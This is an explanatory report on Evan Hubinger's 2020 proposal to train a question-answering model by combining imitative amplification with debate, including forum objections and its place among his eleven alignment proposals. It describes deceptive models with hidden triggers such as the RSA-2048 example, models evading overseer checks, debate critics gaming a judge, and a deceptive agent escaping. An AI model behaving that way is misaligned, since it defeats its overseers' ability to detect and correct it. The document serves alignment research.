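# Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal to combine amplification and debate

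## Amplification, debate and the problem the proposal addressed

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* is a proposal for training a question-answering AI model. Evan Hubinger published it on 5 February 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model learns to imitate a human who has the model's help, and it also earns a reward when this human-model team wins a debate against a copy of itself. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to his résumé, the fellowship began in November 2019, soon after a summer internship at OpenAI under Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both 2018 papers that the proposal draws on.

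### Questions that humans cannot judge

Training a model requires some way to tell how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by whether a program or a person can provide this feedback. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can look at an economic policy, or a plan for securing a large computer network, and reliably say how good it is. Waiting for results is possible but very slow, since a new transit system might yield one data point after ten years. Developers therefore tend to fall back on a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model that pursues the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

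In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the same difficulty as a series of steps. A person can demonstrate some tasks but can only judge others, such as a backflip by a robot with unfamiliar joints. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so may any criticism of that criticism. Both groups of authors proposed that the AI help its human supervisor.

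### Amplification and HCH

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger defines the amplified model, Amp(M), as a human answering a question with access to M, the model being trained. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to give the answer that Amp(M) would give.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The human might ask M which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The human then weighs M's replies and writes an answer, and M trains on the original question paired with that answer. The subquestion about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and the disruption that building would cause.

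At first M answers at random, so it can learn only what the human can answer alone. Once M handles those simple questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and M then learns to copy those answers. Amp(M), the human working with M, stays a little ahead of M. This team can be inefficient as long as it does better than M alone, since even a ten per cent improvement gives M something to learn from. The method depends on the assumption that people can split hard questions into parts usefully enough to achieve that improvement.

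Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in the human's place. M learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers (supervised learning). It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Since a program did the splitting, the experiment did not test whether people can split real questions.

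Suppose that M came to imitate Amp(M) perfectly. For every question Q we would then have

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q),

so that M's answer is the answer of a human who can consult M. But the M which that human consults also answers as a human consulting M would, and the substitution can go on without end. Christiano had described the result in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an unbounded tree of copies of one person. In the transit example the person at the top passes the question about cost to a second copy, who passes construction and maintenance to two more. Nobody would ever assemble such a tree. It describes the behaviour towards which imitative amplification pushes M.

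### Debate

Debate is a game between two copies of a model. In Irving and colleagues' version, both copies see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can find nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

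The reasons for the right answer form a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will have chosen its best line of argument, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. The judge therefore does not need a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

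Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that trains by playing against itself should settle on honest answers, because an opponent could expose a dishonest one. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical claim and tested it only in a toy setting. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Whether human judges would do as well with arguments in ordinary language remained unknown.

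### How close the two schemes are

Irving and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the "approximate equivalence" of debate and amplification, and report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. They compare the two using PSPACE, the complexity class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Standard definitions of PSPACE use either two-player games of polynomial length, such as debates, or recursion to polynomial depth, as in a tree of subquestions.

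The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This algorithm cannot count the primes below a very large number x, but it can judge a debate about the count. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is also wrong, and Bob indicates which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats until only a single number remains, which the judge can check.

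Hubinger later found that amplification and debate match less closely than they seem to. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), he counted a scheme as reaching a class of problems if the human has some strategy under which every optimally trained model answers all of them correctly. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), proves that imitative amplification reaches EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, while it lists debate at PSPACE. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. The difference arises because the chain of subquestions in the proof can be exponentially long. These results assume perfectly trained models, so they show what each scheme could do in principle but provide very little evidence about what a real training run would produce.

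The schemes also differ in practice. In amplification, a separate copy of M answers each subquestion without having to defend a position on the larger question, whereas a debater answers to defend a position it has already taken. M is trained with a target to copy for every answer, while debaters are trained on one verdict for the whole game. Debate also works better when there are too many subquestions to ask. With thousands of possible destinations, Bob only needs to name one that is better than Alice's, while amplification has to work through a tree of comparisons that deepens as the list grows. To bring the schemes closer together, Irving and colleagues suggested training the part of the amplification system that asks subquestions as an adversary that looks for inconsistencies in the answers. They also suggested training debaters partly on statements written by humans.

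Christiano thought debate could help most with this choice of subquestions. In the comments on ESRogs's (2018) forum post *AI Safety via Debate*, he observed that an error deep in an amplification tree might never come up during training, but that a strategic debater could steer towards it.

Hubinger had first tried to use this idea in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), which came out of a conversation with Geoffrey Irving and Buck Shlegeris. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the method.) A second model, the adversary, learns to predict how good M's answer to any question will be. When a question splits into two subquestions, the adversary scores both. The procedure then goes further into the one that M seems more likely to get wrong, and M answers the other by itself. Human effort therefore goes where M most needs correction, and an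 auditor could use the same scores to look for mistakes without expanding the whole tree.

Hubinger also saw new dangers in this scheme. One of the two models might become much stronger than the other, or, if both had acquired their own goals, they could cooperate to keep humans from ever looking at a particular question. The adversary only directs attention. M still learns by imitation, and there is no winner or loser.

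### Imitation or reward

In January 2020, a month before the post on combining the schemes, Hubinger argued that imitative amplification was safer than the alternatives. His argument relies on a property of the loss function, which assigns a number to every possible model and which training reduces. He called a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes.

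No real training run reaches l*, but Hubinger cared about it because of Goodhart's law. A loss function that works well for today's models may stop being a good guide as more capable models achieve lower loss. This is less likely if we know that the function remains a good guide even at its minimum.

Hubinger argued that we know what the optimum of imitation is, namely HCH, a tree of people. One can reason about the tree's parts and how they interact, even if the whole may be strange, and he thought there was a strong case that carefully instructed people would be aligned. He contrasted this with approval-based amplification, which trains M to give answers that Amp(M) would approve of. Its optimum is a tree in which models sit between the humans, each looking for whatever answer will win the most approval. If people can be flattered or fooled, we should expect such models to find out how.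 Hubinger considered having the human write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it, but he doubted that this would help, since the human still reads the model's answer and may be swayed by it.

Hubinger had a similar complaint about debate. False claims are sometimes easier to defend than true ones, because they offer fewer points of attack or sound more persuasive. More fundamentally, nobody knows what optimal play looks like when superhuman players try to persuade a person with arbitrary text.

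Not everyone accepted that HCH was so well understood. One commenter pointed out that human society is also just a lot of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. William Saunders, who had written about both forms of amplification, raised a problem that seems harder to me. He suspected that HCH could answer many questions only if the people in it searched for the answer that would score best, and such a search brings approval-gaming back inside the tree. Hubinger would give instructions forbidding the dangerous kinds of search, and he accepted that this might make HCH less capable.

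Christiano worried about imitation that falls short of the optimum. Amp(M) is supposed to be more capable than M, so M can never copy it exactly, and an inexact copy may lose what made the original worth copying. His essay *Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because it can reproduce the human's failures almost perfectly but can't reproduce the quick successes at all. We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never demonstrates.

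Christiano thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximisation, which in practice means reinforcement learning (RL), where a model tries things and learns from a numerical reward. He had written in the 2018 discussion that in the long run he imagined amplification using both imitation and RL, which would bring it closer to debate. In the usual RL version, the model M produces two answers, a human with M's help picks the better one, and M learns to give answers that get picked. This resembles debate because a judge chooses between two rival answers, but it is also approval-based amplification, which Hubinger distrusted.

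Christiano and Hubinger disagreed again in response to Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. Kokotajlo's dilemma was that a model trained only by a safety scheme might be too weak to compete, while a powerful model given safety training afterwards might already have bad goals and sabotage that training. Christiano replied that he would do both at once, maintaining an agent and a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows" and improving both with every training update. He thought a question-answerer added later would be less intelligent than the agent and could not supply a good reward or recognise catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger answered in the same thread that carefully chosen training questions might be enough, without a full RL objective, and that knowing the optimum of one's loss function had a real safety benefit.

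Hubinger opens the February post by quoting Christiano's comment on joint training as an example of using an auxiliary RL objective, a reward added to the imitation loss to help guide training. He repeats that he is sceptical of amplification that departs from imitation. He then notes that debate has its own RL objective, and asks anyone who wants to add one to amplification, "why not use the RL objective from debate?"

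## The training procedure, step by step

In ordinary debate the two debaters are copies of M, but in Hubinger's version they are copies of Amp(M), so a human with M's help writes the arguments. Each argument is both a move in a game that one side will win and an example for M to copy. Christiano and colleagues had mentioned imitation and reward as alternative ways for a model to learn from its amplified version, and Hubinger's procedure uses both at once.

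### Definitions

The human H and the model M each take a question in natural language and return an answer. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* defines the amplified model by putting a question to the human:

Amp(M)(Q) = H("What answer would you give to Q given access to M?")

(The notation in this section is partly reconstructed from Hubinger's wording and his exchanges with commenters.) One commenter disliked this definition because a person can imagine having access to M without having it. Hubinger had intended the mention of M to mean that the human really has access to it.

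M learns to copy Amp(M), but Amp(M) contains M, so every update to M would also change the answers it is learning to copy. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is a target network, a second copy of the model that stays fixed for a while and is then updated to match the first. In Hubinger's procedure, the human consults such a copy, which keeps the answers steady until the copy is next updated.

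Human time is the other practical difficulty, since a single debate can require many answers. Each time, the procedure therefore randomly decides whether calling the human is worthwhile, and if not, the model answers alone. Hubinger left the exact rule open but pointed to the adversary in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* as one way to decide. In the comments on that proposal, Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, had suggested flipping a coin whose bias depends on the adversary's prediction. Skipping the human does little harm when that prediction is good, but a new adversary predicts badly.

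### The loop

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a question Q from the training distribution. Start an empty transcript S and set t = 0.
2. Ask Amp(M) what argument it would give next on Q, in the context of S. Call the reply arg_t.
3. Add arg_t to S, along with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it. The trace has to contain everything that transparency tools would need to inspect the computation.
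4. Ask Amp(M) whether the debate should go on. If continue_t is true, raise t by one and return to step 2.
5. Ask Amp(M) whether the even-numbered arguments in S helped more than the odd-numbered ones in answering Q. The reply decides the winner.
6. Train M on the results.

In the post, step 4 is a question about whether arg_t is a sufficient answer, so a "yes" would end the debate. This report instead uses "continue = true" to mean that the debate goes on, as Hubinger does in his analysis.

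The arguments are numbered from zero, so the side that speaks first gives the even-numbered ones. Shah asked whether an argument was the same thing as an answer, and Hubinger replied that each argument should include what the debater thinks the answer is. A debate can therefore stop after arg_0 and still give M a complete answer to learn from.

Amp(M) argues for both sides, decides when to stop and picks the winner. This makes the judge stronger than a person working alone, which should help with long or technical arguments. But the judge relies on the same model as the debaters. If M is wrong about Alaska, it may mislead both the human who writes the argument and the human who judges it.

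### Three training signals

The first signal is the debate reward. The winning side earns a fixed reward, say R = +1, and the losing side gets an equal penalty, R = −1.

The imitation loss measures how far M's own answers are from those of Amp(M):

L_imitation = the sum of d(M(q), a) over the answers a that Amp(M) gave

Here q is the question that led to the answer a, and d measures the distance between two pieces of text. The sum presumably includes the decisions about stopping and winning as well as the arguments, so that M also learns to judge. Hubinger did not say which distance to use. That choice matters if M cannot copy perfectly, as Christiano's example of the block-stacking robot showed.

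The third signal is a penalty for the risk of catastrophic behaviour. It comes from relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger had worked on at OpenAI, starting from an idea of Christiano's. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave well on them. This fails if the adversary cannot construct the dangerous input. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The adversary could not provide those factors during training, but someone might publish them after the model is in use.

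The relaxed version only requires the adversary to describe the input. Amp(M) proposes a description α, such as "a text containing the factors of RSA-2048", and then estimates two probabilities. Their product is the penalty:

L_catastrophe = P(input fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

Both probabilities concern the inputs M will receive in use. If Amp(M) estimates that one input in a thousand will fit the description, and that M would behave unacceptably on half of those, the penalty is 0.0005. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting.

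To estimate the second probability, Amp(M) must use the transparency tools to understand what M is computing. Hubinger wanted Amp(M) to remain uncertain unless it could see clearly that M was safe. Training would then keep penalizing an opaque model even if nobody had caught it doing anything wrong.

Because the overseer is built from the model it oversees, Amp(M) may have gone wrong if M has. Hubinger had suggested using an older copy of M that people were already confident in, and checking newer versions before they could change enough to deceive it. A reader of his work on the penalty also worried that training M to look acceptable might only make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but he hoped the check only had to work before M became deceptive, when M would not yet be trying to fool anyone. That seems right, but it means the approach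 depends heavily on catching the problem early.

Hubinger listed three ways of combining the reward with the imitation loss:

- **Weighting.** Add the two with a relative weight, so that M minimises λ × L_imitation − (1 − λ) × R for some λ between 0 and 1.
- **A constraint.** Use an algorithm such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to maximise the reward while keeping performance on the imitation loss above some baseline.
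- **A single reward.** Make the imitation loss part of the reward, so that M earns less when its answers differ from those of Amp(M).

The single reward could teach M to steer a debate towards arguments that will be easy to copy, whether or not they are good, because reinforcement learning usually gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. If the imitation loss stays separate and compares answers one question at a time, it gives M no credit for steering.

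### One question, two debates

Shah asked for a concrete example, such as the choice between Alaska and Bali. Suppose Q is "Where should I go on holiday next week?"

In the shortest possible debate, the human asks M which places are affordable and what the weather will be like. The human uses M's replies to write arg_0, which recommends Alaska and gives reasons. After consulting M again, the human decides that the argument is good enough, so continue_0 is false. M is then trained to give arg_0 in response to Q, as in imitative amplification.

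Step 5 now makes little sense, because there are no odd arguments to compare with arg_0. If the first side wins by default, M earns +1 whatever it recommended, so the reward doesn't reflect whether Alaska was a good choice. M could even learn to help write arguments that persuade the human to stop immediately, since a lone argument cannot lose. The simplest fix would be to give no reward after a single argument.

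Another option would be to reward M for a single argument based on the judge's rating of it, but M could then learn to exploit the fixed judge, with no opponent to point this out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where the judge was a language model, a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up.

Suppose the human is not satisfied with arg_0, so continue_0 is true. The other copy of Amp(M) reads the transcript and writes arg_1, recommending Bali because it is warmer. The debate continues, and the first side replies in arg_2 that the traveller has no passport and that even an expedited one takes two weeks. This satisfies the human, so continue_2 is false. The even arguments win, and the first side earns +1 while the second earns −1.

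This debate gives M seven answers to copy: three arguments, three decisions about whether to continue, and the verdict. The reward is much less specific, since it gives arg_0 and arg_2 the same credit even though the passport decided the outcome.

The reward and the imitation loss also conflict on arg_1. Amp(M) argued for Bali at that point, so the imitation loss trains M to do the same. But arg_1 lost, so the reward discourages the advice that led to it. This conflict might fade over many debates if Amp(M) stops producing losing arguments, which depends on how the human uses M's advice. The discussion under the post was mainly about how the human uses that advice.

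### Objections and replies

One commenter noticed that the loop might never end, because it stops only when Amp(M) is satisfied with an argument, and a weak M may never help the human produce a satisfactory one. The commenter preferred to ask whether the debate should continue, which would let the human abandon a debate that wasn't making progress. A limit on the number of arguments would also work.

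With either change, debates will still tend to be longest when M is weakest. Hubinger considered it an advantage that debate takes over when amplification is not working. But early in training, amplification may fail simply because M knows very little, and then M will not help a debater much either. Starting with easy questions would reduce the problem.

The same commenter doubted that the reward would teach the odd and even sides to oppose each other. If the judge might accept a right answer, M could learn to give it on every turn, whichever side it is helping. Hubinger did not reply to this comment, but he had told Shah that the reward was zero-sum in the usual debate sense. That partly answers the doubt, because two sides that agree cannot both win, and the second speaker still has to be more helpful than the first.

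The second speaker could be more helpful without disagreeing, though, by repeating the first answer with better reasons. This does no harm when the answer is right. But when the answer is wrong and convincing, debate is useful only if someone looks for the error, and the second speaker may find it easier to win by arguing better for the wrong answer. Hubinger's second speaker has more opportunity to agree than the debaters of Irving and colleagues, because it reads arg_0 first, whereas they both commit to an answer at the start.

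The commenter thought that the transcript would work like the state of a recurrent neural network, a memory that the network carries from one step to the next. M would learn to use this memory to end debates and to bring the human's responses closer to its own. The training signals could plausibly produce this behavior, which is different from learning to argue well.

Shah asked why the procedure should inherit the benefits of debate. The case for debate assumes that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so one can study the equilibrium and ignore the training that led to it. Shah could not see why Hubinger's procedure would converge to that equilibrium. Hubinger answered that the debate part was unchanged. If one anneals towards debate, by reducing the weight of the imitation loss to zero, M ends up playing against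 itself for the usual reward. Otherwise the debate reward is one part of the loss.

Shah was not convinced, because M now plays the game through a human. M gives advice, the human turns it into an argument, and M's reward depends on what the human does. Shah gave the example of M advising a rock-paper-scissors player who is biased against paper. When M recommends paper, the player chooses rock a third of the time, but always follows advice to play rock or scissors.

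The equilibrium strategy in this game is to play each move a third of the time. Let p be the share of games in which M recommends paper. The human plays paper in only two thirds of those, so M needs

(2/3) × p = 1/3, which gives p = 1/2.

M should recommend scissors a third of the time, since the human always follows that advice. It should recommend paper half the time and rock only a sixth of the time, because the human plays rock in another sixth of games after ignoring a recommendation of paper. The best advice therefore differs from the equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time.

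If M recommended each move equally often, the human would play rock 4/9 of the time, scissors 3/9 and paper 2/9. An opponent who always played paper would beat rock and lose to scissors, so the human would lose an average of 4/9 − 3/9 = 1/9 of a point per game.

Imitation makes this worse. M learns to recommend what the human actually played, so the share of paper in its recommendations falls by a third each time, from 1/3 to 2/9 to 4/27 and eventually to zero. M ends up recommending rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third.

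| M's advice (rock, paper, scissors) | What the human plays | Average loss per game to an opponent who always plays paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best advice: 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Equal advice: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/9, 2/9, 1/3 | 1/9 |
| After repeated imitation: 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The reward pulls M towards recommending paper half the time, while imitation pulls it towards never recommending paper. If M were trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, it would settle somewhere in between, neither copying the human exactly nor giving the advice most likely to win.

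Shah suggested two possible defences. Perhaps no human we trust enough to use in amplification or debate would have such a bias, since Amp(M) is supposed to be more capable than M. Alternatively, M might at least learn to give whatever advice led the human to make true and useful arguments, although this might conflict with imitation, as it does in the game.

Hubinger said this was basically how he was thinking about it. He mostly wanted the process to end in amplification, so he was not very worried if the debate equilibrium was slightly different. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in most cases, which would let annealing towards debate recover the debate equilibrium.

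The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of what debate was supposed to contribute. The second part depends on how M and Amp(M) come to agree. In rock-paper-scissors, they agree perfectly after repeated imitation because M has adopted the human's bias, and this produces the worst result in the table. Annealing towards debate would let M correct for the bias, so M and the human would play well together. But M would no longer match Amp(M), and if it played its own advice without the human, it would lose a third of a point per game to an opponent who always chose scissors. Hubinger's expectation can help only if the agreement comes from the human learning when to follow M's advice, but the procedure trains only M.

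## Its claimed advantages and its place among the eleven proposals

The first advantage Hubinger lists in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* is that developers can choose whether training ends in pure amplification, pure debate, or somewhere in between, though he wanted it to end in amplification.

### Two ways to slide between amplification and debate

Developers can anneal the weighted loss, λ × L_imitation − (1 − λ) × R. If they gradually raise λ from 0.5 to 1, the debate reward's weight falls to zero and M ends up as an ordinary imitative amplification model. Lowering λ to 0 instead leaves only the debate reward.

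The other way is through the length of the debates. A debate that stops after arg_0 amounts to imitative amplification, and the procedure becomes more like debate as the debates get longer. Hubinger especially liked that this could happen without anyone adjusting it.

If developers force every debate to stop after one argument, the debate reward is always the same, so M learns only by imitation. Longer debates do not remove imitation, because M still learns to copy each argument. Developers can remove it only through the weight λ.

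Either method can make training end in HCH, the tree of humans consulting humans. Hubinger concluded that the procedure was about as likely to be outer aligned at optimum as imitative amplification alone.

### What debate was supposed to add

Hubinger also expected the procedure to benefit from a reinforcement learning (RL) objective. Shah named two common reasons for adding one. The first is that some tasks, such as Atari games, suit RL, and a model can learn useful representations by practising them. The second is that a model that cannot imitate perfectly may need a reward to learn which errors matter, as the block-stacking robot did. Shah guessed that Hubinger had the second reason in mind, and Hubinger confirmed it.

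This is a problem for annealing, because M will still be imperfect when the reward meant to correct its imitation errors reaches zero. The robot will then be learning from imitation alone again, which favours knocking over the blocks. Developers could keep a small weight on the reward, but then the best possible model would no longer be exactly HCH.

Another claimed benefit is that debaters have an incentive to find arguments that people would not have thought of. Imitation does little to encourage this because a human writes every answer that M copies, whereas the debate reward favours any advice that wins.

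*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Shah co-wrote at Google DeepMind, gives some idea of what such a reward produces. One model solved mathematics problems and criticised its own solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble about the wording of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when the model trained on known correct answers. In early runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge.

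The reward thus encouraged some useful criticism along with anything else that persuaded the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise calls debate a promising way to train models but describes keeping them from exploiting the judge as an open challenge. In Hubinger's procedure, a human turns M's advice into an argument and might leave out the quibbles. The DeepMind experiment had no human in that role and no imitation loss, so it does not show whether this would help.

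Finally, Hubinger wanted debaters to use transparency tools on each other, so that one side could win by showing that the other was being deceptive. He later described a practical obstacle. Debaters have to learn how to inspect a model, what bad behaviour looks like, and that inspecting models wins debates. The obvious way to teach them is with examples of deceptive models, but the training is meant to avoid creating any.

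Hubinger wrote that the scheme's inner alignment was "still quite questionable" and would probably depend on which transparency tools were available. He nevertheless liked the approach and thought it deserved more work.

### The tenth of eleven proposals

In May 2020, Hubinger posted *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, and a paper version followed in December. The tenth proposal is "amplification with auxiliary RL objective + relaxed adversarial training", and Hubinger cites the February post in one sentence as a concrete example of it.

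The tenth proposal generalizes the February scheme by letting the reward come from any task that the human performs with M's help, not just winning a debate. M's answers to the human's questions count as its actions, and M gets more reward when the human does better. M still learns to imitate Amp(M) and is still penalized for the risk of catastrophe.

Hubinger assessed every proposal on four criteria:

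- **Outer alignment:** if a model really were trying to achieve the training objective, would we like that model?
- **Inner alignment:** how can training guarantee that the model is trying to achieve that objective and not something else?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished model be able to do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

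He included the last two because a proposal to do nothing would be perfectly safe but would not help. He ordered the eleven proposals for ease of explanation, not to rank them.

### Outer alignment

Hubinger's assessment of outer alignment depends on which part of the loss developers anneal away. If they remove the reward, the limit of training is HCH, as in imitative amplification. If they remove the imitation loss, the limit is whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the chosen task. He thought developers would usually want to remove the reward because HCH is much easier to understand.

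He also considered keeping both, so that M would maximise the reward while staying within some fixed distance of HCH. Whether this is safe depends on how one measures the distance and on whether a system slightly different from HCH is still about as safe.

A further problem is that nobody can measure the distance from HCH, because nobody can build it. Developers can only compare M with Amp(M). Suppose that M's answers are never further than ε from those of Amp(M), and that an error in M's answers causes an error at most k times as large in the answer of the human who consults M. Let D be the greatest distance between M and HCH. For an ordinary measure of distance,

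D ≤ ε + kD, and so D ≤ ε / (1 − k) if k is less than 1.

If the human halves M's errors, M can be up to 2ε from HCH. If the human removes only a tenth of each error, the limit is 10ε, and if the human doesn't reduce the errors, there is no limit. A model close to Amp(M) may therefore be far from HCH unless the human is good at noticing mistakes.

Shah raised a more basic objection in the comments on *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He did not usually think about outer alignment in terms of optimal behaviour, because optimal behaviour in the real world can be very strange. For almost any loss function, the best strategy is arguably to hack the computer so that the loss is always zero. This applies to imitation too, so even a scheme that anneals towards HCH has HCH as its optimum only if M cannot tamper with the loss.

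### Inner alignment

The catastrophe penalty has to push M away from deception throughout training, and Hubinger thought the RL objective could make this easier or harder. The objective could help if the skills that earn reward are also useful for overseeing M. M earns its reward through a human, so it has to learn to present its information in a form the human can use, which might also make M easier to inspect. But M is also learning to give answers that change what the human does, and it could do that by misleading them.

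The reward also weakens myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, rather than by its consequences. Such a model would have no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit, and Hubinger hoped that overseers could check for myopia more easily than for deception itself. Imitation is compatible with myopia because it compares one answer at a time. In a debate, the reward comes at the end, so M has a reason to plan several arguments ahead.

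Hubinger explained the difference in *AI safety via market making*, a related proposal he posted in June. A debater has to look ahead within a debate, but it should not care about other debates. Otherwise it might behave well in some debates so that its developers release it, and then pursue its own goals. An overseer must therefore determine how far ahead a model is planning. If M only had to consider its current answer, the overseer would just have to check that it was not planning ahead at all. Hubinger expected this to be considerably easier. When a reader of the overview asked what checking for myopia would involve, Hubinger replied that nobody yet knew whether a program could do it or it would take a human.

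Annealing does not solve this problem. If M became deceptive while the reward was still active, it could then imitate HCH very well for as long as that served its goals. The imitation loss would be low, so it would not push M to change. Choosing HCH as the end point therefore helps with outer alignment but does not determine what M learns during training.

### Competitiveness

Adding a reward gives M a richer training signal. The reward can train M to carry out long tasks in which the value of an early step only becomes clear much later, while imitation gives M feedback on individual answers before the reward arrives. However, developers also have to run the RL task, which takes up human time when the task is debate.

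Hubinger was unsure whether M would keep what it learned from the reward once the reward was gone. He hoped M would keep any useful behaviour that HCH was capable of. For this to work, doing well on the RL task probably has to be highly correlated with imitating HCH well. He suggested language modelling and tasks based on human approval, including debate, as good candidates.

Debate is a plausible choice of reward because debating well and imitating people's answers both require knowing which considerations people find helpful. But the two skills stop correlating whenever a false answer is easier to defend than a true one, a problem Hubinger himself raised about debate. In those cases, training on the debate reward would teach M habits that imitation training then has to undo.

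Recent work on mathematical reasoning suggests that the transition itself may be difficult. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of supervised training, which teaches a model to copy given answers, when it follows RL. They found that supervised training changed the model's parameters much more than RL did, and suspected that it overwrote what RL had taught. RL's changes were also more fragile. Undoing a random half of them reduced average accuracy from 35.5% to 29.9%, while doing the same after supervised training reduced it only from 29.3% to 28.4%.

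The experiments used small models and did not involve debate. Yuan and colleagues' method trained models to copy answers from a stronger model or a human expert, while Hubinger's procedure trains M to copy answers from Amp(M), which includes M. If M has learned something useful from debate, the human in Amp(M) may use it when writing an answer, and M would then learn it again by imitation. Forgetting could therefore be less severe. Yuan and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing the parameters that RL had changed most, but doing this in Hubinger's procedure would risk preserving any bad habits M had learned from debate.

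How well the proposal performs also depends on annealing. If training converges to HCH, the finished model can do what HCH can do. That might be enough if people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, but not if some problems require a sudden insight that no tree of humans could reproduce. If developers instead keep the reward and use imitation as a constraint, performance could improve because M is better at working with people, or suffer because the best strategies are too far from HCH.

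### The safer the limit, the less of debate remains

The arguments for the procedure's safety and usefulness rely on different end points for training. Hubinger considered it about as safe as imitative amplification because it can end in HCH. But when λ reaches 1, the loss no longer contains the debate reward, and the best possible model is the same as it would be without any debates. If M had found an argument that no tree of humans would produce, perfect imitation of HCH would remove it. M would also no longer have an incentive to expose deception in an opponent.

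Debate could still help in practice, because imitation reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. With the finite resources of real training, debate might bring M closer to HCH than imitation could. This benefit is more modest than the February post suggests, and it depends on how closely debating well correlates with imitating HCH.

Keeping some of the reward would preserve more of debate but weaken the argument that the result is safe. One reader who graded all eleven proposals for competitiveness and trustworthiness gave the tenth "medium" and "medium-low", matching the grades for imitative amplification with the same catastrophe penalty.

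The eleventh proposal, amplification alongside RL, avoids part of this conflict. The tenth proposal trains a single model on a joint objective, while the eleventh trains an agent and a separate question-answerer, M, as in Christiano's comment on joint training. The agent learns from the reward, and M learns to tell the human whatever they need to know to predict the agent's actions. Developers then discard the agent and use only M.

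M can be perfect at both prediction and imitation, provided that HCH can predict the agent. M can therefore reach HCH even if developers never anneal the prediction loss away. M's training also remains myopic, since M is never rewarded for what happens later. However, the approach adds a second model, the agent, which may be dangerous. A deceptive agent could choose its actions to influence M's training, or escape and cause harm before anyone discards it.

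The table compares these proposals with debate. Hubinger's version of debate includes cross-examination, in which one side can question earlier copies of the other. In theory, this lets debate solve problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if it cannot find them that quickly. NEXP contains EXP and is probably larger. The February procedure has no cross-examination.

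| Proposal | Limit of training | Main worry about inner alignment | Training signal | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with a catastrophe penalty | HCH | M may learn to pass the overseer's checks while hiding what it is doing | Imitation only | That of HCH |
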